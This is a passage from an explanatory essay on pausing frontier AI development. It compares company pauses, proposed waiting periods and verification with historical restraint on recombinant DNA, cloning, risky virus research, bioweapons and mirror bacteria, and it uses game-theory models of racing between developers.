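| Draft agreement, November 2025 | Danger of catastrophe from superintelligence | Large training runs and research that gets round the limit | No fixed date | States, with inspections | Development can continue without that danger |
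| Amodei, September and November 2026 | AI speeding up AI research, and incidents with agents | Use of new models to build successors, and models without matching safeguards | 60 to 90 days for each wait | A government agency, with evaluators inside companies | The wait ends, or safeguards catch up |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | Faster progress and weaker monitoring | Development beyond an agreed capability limit | No fixed date | Developers, under a shared standard | Monitoring reaches a set milestone |

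### What the companies say they did

Nearly everything known about the companies' pauses comes from the companies.

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities, but it dropped this promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new policy, the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic could drop the promise without anyone else's agreement, whereas only Parliament can change Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research.

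OpenAI said in August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused again in September, and says the second pause covered training and evaluation of its most capable models, made time for safety and security work, and came "at a real competitive cost".

Anthropic announced its own measures in Amodei's November essay. It had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, Amodei said the delay helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security problems. He said he would extend it if he was not satisfied with progress by January. The company had also pushed back full internal use of one frontier model. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI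 models to improve safety* that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up.

Anthropic also adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period. After training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait that long before using the model for research that would make future models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Work on safety and security is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment.

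Amodei said no incident had led to the delay. If so, the delay is the closest of these measures to the 1974 pause, since the biologists also stopped before anything had gone wrong.

### Is pacing too little?

Some critics of the 2023 letter thought it asked for far too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, refused to sign it because he thought the only adequate response was an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs.

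The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose judgements Gan used, has made a similar objection to Amodei's plan and tried to put numbers on it. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes the waiting period but thinks it should be longer. He gives these median estimates of how much later two milestones would arrive:

| Waiting period | AI fully automates AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
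| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months later | about 3.5 to 5 months later |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

The forecasters assumed that the longer wait began in January 2027 and applied to every small improvement in an AI model, which favours the policy. They assumed that the 14-day wait stayed in force throughout the period of rapid progress. The figures come from a forecasting model of events that nobody has seen, and the range around each median is wide. They are more useful for comparing policies than for predicting dates.

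Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is probably this small because research continues during the delay. By January the company's scientists may have found better methods, so they may train a better model than they would have in November.

Amodei, however, calls six weeks "very substantial", because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both men could be right, since a company with a three-month lead loses about half of it by delaying six weeks, even if the field as a whole hardly slows. For the same reason, the money a company gives up is a poor measure of the safety gained.

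They disagree mainly about how much time safety research needs. In September Amodei wrote that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Lifland doubts that anyone is just a year or two from knowing how to make superintelligence safe, and thinks the slowdown has to last many years. Since the American lead over China is much shorter than that, he concludes that an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiated one, such as the November 2025 draft. If China refused, he would resume as slowly as possible without falling behind.

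Neither estimate of the time needed has much evidence behind it, since nobody has made a superintelligent system safe. But Amodei's plan depends on the shorter estimate being right. If it is wrong, a government can lengthen his waiting periods only while it still has the power to do so.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant country. This is a good question because such a pause would keep authoritarian states from developing powerful AI first, but Amodei's other two reasons for going ahead would remain.

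### Can outsiders check?

Tech Trenches asks how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened. The company chose the original date, will choose the new one and will decide when its security is good enough. It also decides which work counts as safety research during the 14-day wait. Commenters on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) suggested that Anthropic might have just finished pre-training other models and planned to spend those weeks on post-training anyway.

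There is some evidence that the delay is real. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had already told investors in its share prospectus, filed in October, that it had chosen to delay pre-training a new model for more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences, so even Tech Trenches, a hostile critic, believes the company delayed some work. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post expected employees to expose a fake pause. This evidence doesn't show how much work stopped.

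Evaluators working inside AI companies could settle such questions. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks from August to October examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and plausibly between 1.3 and 3 times as fast. It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. Outsiders had therefore checked Amodei's central claim, although Tech Trenches says that Anthropic removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative.

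Mowshowitz reports that evaluators do not see everything an employee would, because companies want to protect their trade secrets. He also doubts that risk reports and tests will change much unless somebody can act on bad results. But checking the existing pauses would require access to few secrets. METR could confirm the date pre-training started and inspect a log of which projects used a new model during its first 14 days. It would also need permission to publish its findings if the company had broken its promise.

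### Does it serve the leading companies?

In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and for government power to block dangerous models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) said critics would likely accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance or of using frightening predictions as marketing. The same month, Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* noted that Anthropic had called for a way to pause only days after confidentially filing for its share listing.

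Tech Trenches makes this charge most fully. Anthropic released new models ten days after Amodei's September essay and ten days before its shares began trading. It published the November essay eleven days after the listing, and the shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, though part of the rise may have come from the index funds. The law Amodei wants would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, but a newcomer trying to get there would have to pay for the same tests and evaluators with much less money.

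The timing is weak evidence, because a company that often releases products and raises money will usually have done one or the other shortly before any announcement. Parts of Amodei's position also don't obviously help Anthropic. He wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws than Congress does, and he doesn't want compliance with a safety law to protect companies from being sued. The burden on newcomers is a stronger objection, though legislators could reduce it by paying for the tests or by applying the rules only to models above a set level of capability.

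Anthropic's requests to legislators are better evidence of its position than the writing of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Tech Trenches says that a draft bill Anthropic had promoted in Congress leaked in October. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only if the model was about to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly injure over 50 people. It would also have overridden some state safety rules, though an Anthropic official then said the company would change that wording. If this account is right, the company's private proposal was considerably weaker than the one Amodei published six weeks later, and the next bill Anthropic supports will show which proposal it favours.

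### Harms that already exist

Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, whose research the 2023 letter cited, objected that its talk of powerful digital minds distracted from harms companies were already causing: the exploitation of workers, the taking of other people's data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose how they built their systems and to answer for the results.

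The letter mentioned propaganda and lost jobs, but neither a six-month stop on training new models nor a 60-day waiting period would help someone whose work is already in the training data. People who mainly care about these harms have little reason to support pacing, and may worry that it will use up legislators' attention.

However, a government can restrict dangerous training and also protect workers, although the two programmes compete for legislative time. Axios reports that in June Amodei accompanied his safety proposals with a plan to address economic disruption, which included wage insurance and a larger social safety net. METR's evaluators could in principle report on a company's use of data as well as on its safety.

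### Will rivals slow down?

The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American in June that there was "zero chance" of a slowdown, and that Musk would never slow down, let alone China. Three months later, Musk called Amodei "right" and Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development, according to Financial Express' *'We must slow the pace'* (2026). Altman also promised to give independent evaluators the access Amodei had proposed, but Musk's post did not commit his company to anything.

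Another comment on StanislavKrym's post explains why a company might fear AI and still refuse to stop alone. Suppose its leaders think there is an 80 per cent chance of a good outcome if they build the most powerful systems quickly, but only 60 per cent if a rival does. By their estimate, stopping would make a bad outcome more likely. But every company can believe this about itself. A sincere company should at least support rules that would apply to everyone, which Anthropic and OpenAI both say they do.

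Competing companies may also break competition law if they agree to limit what they produce. Amodei acknowledged in September that some useful forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons. In June, OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, had to decide the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. OpenAI now complains that it has to make major safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards.

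### What the governments have done

In September President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. Amodei says it supports steps similar to his embedded evaluators, but the accord is voluntary. He also welcomed a new hotline on which the United States and China can report AI incidents to each other. It may help in an emergency, but it does not slow AI development.

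In November the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop China and other countries from using advanced AI chips remotely. Chinese companies had been unable to buy the best chips since 2022, so some rented them from data centres in places such as Southeast Asia. An economist quoted in *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026) expects the rule to slow Chinese AI companies but also to bring more customers to Chinese chipmakers. The rule is a binding measure to slow AI, but it applies to foreign developers.

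China has moved in a similar direction. On 16 October its commerce ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, many related to AI, to its export control list. Fourteen would become illegal to export and 26 would need a licence. Companies had to start registering exports of all 40 immediately (ChinaTalk, *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*, 2026). The rules could make it harder for foreigners to obtain Chinese models, but they are not a reply to Amodei and would not directly limit what Chinese companies may train.

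Presidents Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen in the week of the American announcement, with AI and export controls expected on the agenda. According to Lotz, calls for new AI restrictions were growing in Washington as control of Congress was about to change. Amodei had outlined principles for a federal law, but according to Tech Trenches, his speed limit had no sponsor or bill text yet.

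## When does restraint hold, and does AI meet the conditions?

Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, points out that people pursue very few of the technologies they could, and that even valuable ones can wait a long time. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould stopped bacteria growing, but nobody tried seriously to turn it into a drug until 1939, even though bacterial illness killed about 300,000 Americans in 1930 alone. The claim that if a technology is possible, somebody will build it, often made by people who doubt that anyone can slow AI, is therefore false if taken literally.

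A more careful version of the claim is that somebody will eventually build anything that offers a large advantage to a company or a state. *Are technologies inevitable* gives one reason to believe this. Inventors could make a huge number of things, but the useful ones may be few, and people can probably discover the same regularities of nature by many routes. If so, stopping one laboratory would only delay a discovery. This is a better objection to bans than to pauses, because a pause is only meant to delay.

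Believing the claim can also help make it true. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes two historians who warn that this belief has consequences when influential people hold it. For example, a minister certain that a rival will build superintelligence has little reason to ask the rival to stop.

### Human cloning

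In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had replaced the nucleus of an egg with one from an adult sheep's cell, and they needed 277 tries to get one lamb. Within weeks President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning. The Council of Europe opened a protocol against human cloning for signature in 1998, Britain outlawed human cloning in 2001, and in 2005 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it by 84 votes to 34.

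In 2002 a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement claimed to have produced a cloned baby, but it never offered evidence. Chinese scientists reported in 2018 that they had cloned two macaque monkeys, so a human clone may be technically possible. Nearly 30 years after Dolly the sheep, nobody has credibly reported cloning a human, even in the United States, which has no federal law against it.

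This refutes the literal claim, but practical factors strongly reinforced the moral objection. Cloned animals often die before or soon after birth, and most infertile couples can try IVF or donated eggs and sperm instead. Scientists gave up only using cloning to start human pregnancies, which few people wanted, and kept using the technique for other purposes. In 2013, for example, a team in Oregon made stem cells from cloned human embryos.

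### Dangerous virus research

In 2011 two research teams, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, altered a deadly bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers agreed the following January to stop such work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In October 2014, after accidents with dangerous microbes in federal laboratories that summer, the US government stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

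The funding pause halted 21 projects, but the National Institutes of Health later exempted ten of them. Scientists argued about which experiments the definition covered, because nobody can be sure in advance what a mutation will do. The government ended the pause in December 2017, when it introduced a special review for such proposals.

The government could easily enforce this pause because it controlled the grants, but it could only ask privately funded researchers to join, and laboratories abroad could continue with other money. The pause also didn't settle whether the experiments were worth the risk. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension of funding until officials had written a stricter policy.

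### Biological weapons

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. He could give up these weapons because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. A treaty against developing or stockpiling biological weapons opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, but it did not provide for inspectors.

The Soviet Union signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments did not grasp the scale of the programme until a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed. Ken Alibek, another of its leading scientists, later said he had believed that the Americans were cheating too.

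AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* gives this programme as its best example of a government doing in secret what most people consider unethical. One of the two strongest military powers violated the treaty for the treaty's first 17 years, though most of the nearly 190 current members have probably kept to it.

### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might escape the immune systems of people, animals and plants. The molecules of these bacteria would be mirror images of the usual ones, and immune systems recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. The scientists thought that making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a lot of money. They asked laboratories not to try, and funders not to fund the work, unless compelling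 evidence emerged that mirror life was safe.

Some of the signatories had been working towards mirror cells, just as Boyer and Cohen had been working on recombinant DNA when they signed the 1974 letter. In 2025 a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium. Researchers still disagree about how early to stop. A mirror ribosome, which would build mirror proteins, could help them make longer-lasting drugs, but it would be a step towards making a mirror bacterium.

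As of 2026, nobody is known to have made a mirror bacterium. No treaty bans mirror bacteria by name, so the restraint still depends on scientists and funders. Their agreement hasn't had a hard test, because nobody has yet been able to break it. The same was true of the 14-day limit on embryo research in its early decades, when researchers couldn't keep embryos alive in the lab that long.

### How the choice of cases affects the evidence

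Maas says he has listed about 160 candidates for technologies that people delayed, restrained or abandoned, many of which need much more analysis. They differ a great deal. Edward Teller's ten-gigaton nuclear bomb never got past the planning stage. In England, inventors neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars partly to buyers who saw petrol cars as more masculine, though poor batteries may explain it just as well.

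AI Impacts, a research group Grace helped to found, looks for narrower cases, in which somebody expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harm to others. Its researchers find possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching, according to the group's *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*.

A list compiled this way can't show how often restraint succeeds, because nobody searched equally hard for temptations that people gave in to. The 160 cases might come from 200 temptations or from 20,000. The list may also miss many successes because, as Maas argues, people forget abandoned technologies. There is no reason to expect the two biases to cancel out.

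The lists are more useful for finding out what made restraint possible. AI Impacts examined nuclear power, solar geoengineering and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Its *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023) estimates that solar geoengineering, using particles to cool the planet, would cost $1 billion to $10 billion a year, while a large country could gain at least tens of billions a year by mid-century. No country has done it, partly because most climate scientists oppose even the research.

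That opposition was less secure than it looked. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on publishing about geoengineering, the number of papers on it rose more than twentyfold in two years. AI Impacts also admits that it often can't tell who would have profited. A faster vaccine might save many thousands of lives without earning its maker much more, in which case the company would have had no strong financial incentive to pursue it.

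### When each developer gains by continuing

Grace uses simple games to examine whether AI developers have to race. Suppose two developers, A and B, each decide whether to pause. A developer that continues loses 1 unit. If only one continues, it also takes 10 units from the other. In each cell below, A's result comes first.

| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −10, 9 |
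| A continues | 9, −10 | −1, −1 |

If B pauses, A gains 9 by continuing and nothing by pausing. If B continues, A loses 1 by continuing and 10 by pausing. A therefore does better by continuing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. In this situation, known as the prisoner's dilemma, both continue and lose 1 each, although they would have lost nothing if both had paused.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models the AI race between states by measuring each state's security as its own capability minus some multiple of its rival's, so a state that pauses alone always becomes less secure. But this formula leaves out the risk of a disaster that would hurt both states, which is the main reason people give for pausing.

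### When each prefers to stop if the other does

Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of disaster if anyone continues, and that each developer would lose 10 units in a disaster. If there is no disaster, the original rules apply.

| | B pauses | B continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A pauses | 0, 0 | −10, −1 |
| A continues | −1, −10 | −6, −6 |

If B pauses, A now does better by pausing too, because it would lose 1 unit on average by continuing. If B continues, A still does better by continuing, because it loses 6 instead of 10. Each developer wants to do whatever the other does, so they could settle into either a pause or a race. Political scientists call this a trust dilemma.

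The games differ in the probability of disaster, *d*. Continuing alone is worth 9 − 20*d*, which is negative when *d* is above 45 per cent. If B continues, A should also continue unless *d* is above 90 per cent, at which point A does better by pausing whatever B does.

These thresholds depend on Grace's invented payoffs, in which losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster that ruins everyone. If the disaster meant a loss of 100 units instead of 10, A would prefer a joint pause at any risk above about 8 per cent. Two governments that agree on the probability of disaster could therefore still have different incentives to pause, if one fears losing to its rival more than it fears an AI disaster.

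*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result in a model where one state is ahead. If both states fear a loss of control enough, each pauses out of self-interest. With somewhat less fear they face a trust dilemma, and with less still they race. Racing is most likely when the two are nearly level. In another case, the leader pauses out of caution and the laggard uses the pause to catch up.

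Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control of AI is rising, which would make a pause more likely. Their evidence is mostly open letters and opinion polls, and two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which organised some of the letters. Polls of voters are weak evidence of what the American and Chinese leaders fear.

Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, think the usual argument for racing defeats itself. States would need to race only if superintelligence gave the winner a decisive military advantage. But a nuclear-armed rival that expected to lose its deterrent might attack the leader's data centres before the race was won. And if spies could steal the technology, the lead would not last. Both dangers are plausible, though a government might still race if it thought its rival would neither attack nor agree to stop.

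AI companies are racing, but that doesn't show that racing is in their interest. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares them to cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Whether the cities should race depends on what is inside the horses.

### What verification changes

In the prisoner's dilemma, verification has to discourage cheating. Suppose A and B agree to pause, but B will resume work and race A if it catches A cheating in time. A gains 9 by cheating if B misses it and loses 1 if B catches it. Honesty is the better choice for A only if B has at least a 90 per cent chance of catching the cheating in time.

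Other payoffs give a much less demanding answer. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) assigns each country 2.5 for a joint pause, 1.0 for a race, 3.2 for a successful secret advance and 0.6 for waiting while its rival advances. Successful cheating gains a country only 0.7 more than a joint pause, so a 32 per cent chance of detection is enough to deter it. But inspectors with that detection rate would miss about two out of three secret programmes if a country cheated anyway.

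In the trust dilemma, A doesn't want to cheat a partner that has stopped, so verification only has to reassure A that B has stopped. With the payoffs in the second table, A should pause if it is more than 80 per cent sure that B has stopped. At exactly 80 per cent, A loses 2 units on average whether it pauses or continues. If Alibek's memory is accurate, inspections might have helped with biological weapons by showing Soviet scientists that the Americans had stopped.

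*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) adds that verification makes it harder for a cheat to build a large lead, which reduces the gain from cheating. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that verification calms the early part of a race, but that a state may launch an unsafe system of its own if it learns that its rival has almost finished. It recommends an agreement to share the winner's gains, so that coming second is less frightening.

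### Why a pause gets harder to keep

In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind the leader and at first gets 81 per cent of its progress by copying the leader's methods. If the leader pauses alone, the follower has less to copy as it gets closer, so it needs 12 months rather than six to catch up. A leading country can therefore pause alone for a while without losing its lead.

Both countries keep acquiring chips during a pause, and Gan assumes that their computing power doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later in the pause has more chips and catches up sooner, so the other country has less time to notice and respond. Inspectors then have to work faster, which costs more.

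| Months into the pause | Months a secret programme needs to catch up | Would both countries still pay for enough inspection? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.3 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after almost 19 months, when inspection costs more than the countries gain by cooperating. If inspection cost half as much, they could continue until about month 32, but if it cost twice as much, they would never start. Two countries that began level would have less time, because neither would depend on copying the other.

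Gan chose the payoffs and inspection costs for illustration, so the model is not a sound basis for planning a 19-month treaty. The mechanism is more convincing than the dates. Even if two countries fully obey a pause and the gap between them stays the same, they can have more to fear from each other every month. Limiting the number of new chips or making inspection cheaper would slow that increase.

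### Seven conditions for restraint

Some conditions make cheating easier to catch. People need **a clear line**, such as the birth of a cloned baby, so they can agree when someone has crossed it. Violations also have to be **detectable**, which they were not under the treaty on biological weapons. Having **few capable actors** means fewer people to watch and persuade. **Control over money or materials** lets an authority stop work without finding every laboratory, as the US government did with virus research.

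Other conditions reduce the gain from cheating. When **demand is weak**, a violator gains little. **Substitutes** have a similar effect, because people can get most of what they want another way. Infertile couples could use IVF instead of cloning, and Nixon could rely on nuclear weapons instead of biological ones.

**Shared fear** can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, but only if the parties fear the same thing and each knows that the others fear it too. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria thought that nobody would benefit from making them, so they had little reason to fear that a colleague would get ahead.

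None of these conditions guarantees restraint, and a strong one can make up for a weak one. The table rates three technologies against them.

| Condition | Recombinant DNA in 1974 | Heritable editing | Frontier AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear line | Met. The letter named two types of experiment. | Met. Nobody may start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. | Mostly unmet. Inspectors could measure computing, but not how dangerous a model will be. |
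| Few capable actors | Met. The method was new, and leading users signed the letter. | Partly met. Many laboratories have the tools, but few can edit embryos well. | Partly met. Few companies can train a leading model, but others can copy some of its abilities. |
| Control over money or materials | Partly met. Most of the work needed public grants, though nobody threatened to withdraw them. | Partly met. Regulators can close clinics, but private investors can pay for work abroad. | Met for now. A few factories make nearly all advanced chips. |
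| Detectable violations | Partly met. Scientists knew each other's work and wanted to publish. | Partly met. A child is hard to hide, but an edit is easy to hide. | Partly met. Large data centres are visible, but the purpose of their work is not. |
| Weak demand | Met. There were no products or patients yet. | Mostly met. Few couples have no other way to have a healthy genetic child. | Unmet. Companies, customers and armed forces all want better models. |
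| Available substitutes | Partly met. Scientists could do other experiments while they waited. | Mostly met. Most couples can use embryo testing, and others can use donated eggs or sperm. | Partly met. Existing models are useful, but they don't keep a company or state ahead. |
| Shared fear | Partly met. Scientists were uncertain more than afraid, but few wanted to take the chance. | Mostly met. Nearly all experts think it unsafe today. | Partly met. Several company leaders say they are afraid, but governments put more weight on rivalry. |

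Heritable editing meets more of the conditions for restraint than frontier AI does, as did recombinant DNA in 1974. Restraint on AI could still hold, but it would need much more deliberate enforcement than the 1974 pause, which needed no inspectors because hardly anyone had a reason to cheat.

### Where AI is easier to restrain

The concentrated supply of chips is the strongest reason to think restraint could hold for AI. An authority that controlled the few chip factories could limit even developers who had never agreed to restraint. By contrast, no government could have tracked the enzymes and bacteria that biologists used for recombinant DNA, and a laboratory can now order the materials for gene editing cheaply.

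Stopping a new capability is also easier than stopping the spread of an existing one. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* makes this point about technologies in general: once designs and skills exist, people can see the benefits and copy them. A pause on training would take effect before that stage. If a dangerous model already existed, Barnett says, inspectors would have to look for forbidden uses of it or check that chips ran only approved models.

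### Where AI is harder to restrain

Commercial demand is the most obvious difference between AI and genetics. Maas notes that the technologies governments abandoned often took years to build and earned nothing during that time. AI companies can sell each model while they work on the next.

Rivalry between states is also stronger over AI. A country that edited embryos to produce healthier or cleverer children would wait decades for any military or economic advantage, while a better AI model could help with cyberattacks within months. Grace observes that many countries avoided genetic manipulation of humans without any explicit agreement, even though it might have made them more competitive. The long wait for any benefit probably made that easier.

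*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that American and Chinese officials and companies use the race as an excuse to avoid safety rules, even though a lead in AI doesn't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months. This weakens the case for sacrificing safety to gain a few months, unless AI starts to improve itself during those months.

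The threshold for a pause on AI would also keep moving, because regulators would have to lower any limit on computing power repeatedly as training became more efficient. Each change would reopen the argument. A ban on pregnancies with edited embryos would not need such updates, because the banned act will be the same in 20 years. AI Impacts adds that an inspector can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a model from one that is updating a search engine.

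One violation could also matter far more with AI than with genetic modification. He Jiankui's experiment affected three children, and the norm against heritable editing survived it. Two nuclear plants are roughly twice as risky as one, so building fewer still reduces the risk. But if a single AI system could cause a global disaster, a rule might fail completely even if 99 of 100 developers obeyed it. Restraint on AI may therefore have to be stricter than the kind that worked in genetics, even though the conditions for it are mostly worse.

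### Who uses the comparisons, and who rejects them

Grace cites recombinant DNA and human genetic modification as evidence that caution about valuable technologies is common. *The Singularity Controversy, Part I* (2016) reports her earlier finding that the scientists at Asilomar and people worried about AI faced some of the same difficulties, such as reasoning about new and complicated risks. The paper concludes that the risk from AI is essentially like that from any powerful technology.

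*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) is more doubtful about precedents of any kind. AI might increase economic output tenfold or more, and few if any earlier technologies could have done that, so there is little history of people resisting such a large gain. This is a serious objection to using gene editing or cloning to forecast what will happen with AI. It is a weaker objection to using them to learn which conditions help restraint hold, because those conditions would work the same way with a larger gain at stake, but would have to be stronger.

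The nuclear comparison is more popular than the genetic one. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that use it to draw lessons for AI. Some propose to track chips the way inspectors track uranium, or to create an international agency like the one that inspects nuclear plants. Critics reply that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, is mostly software, and comes largely from private companies. People also disagree far more about how dangerous AI is than about how dangerous nuclear weapons are.

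Hatz accepts these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, because failed policies can be as instructive as successful ones. In 1946 the United States proposed that an international body control all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union refused, seeing the plan as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A later treaty to stop the spread of nuclear weapons succeeded, but only once the two superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the bomb from everyone else. One of the works Hatz reviews concludes that a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would look like. China could see an American proposal to freeze AI at today's level as another attempt to preserve the American lead.
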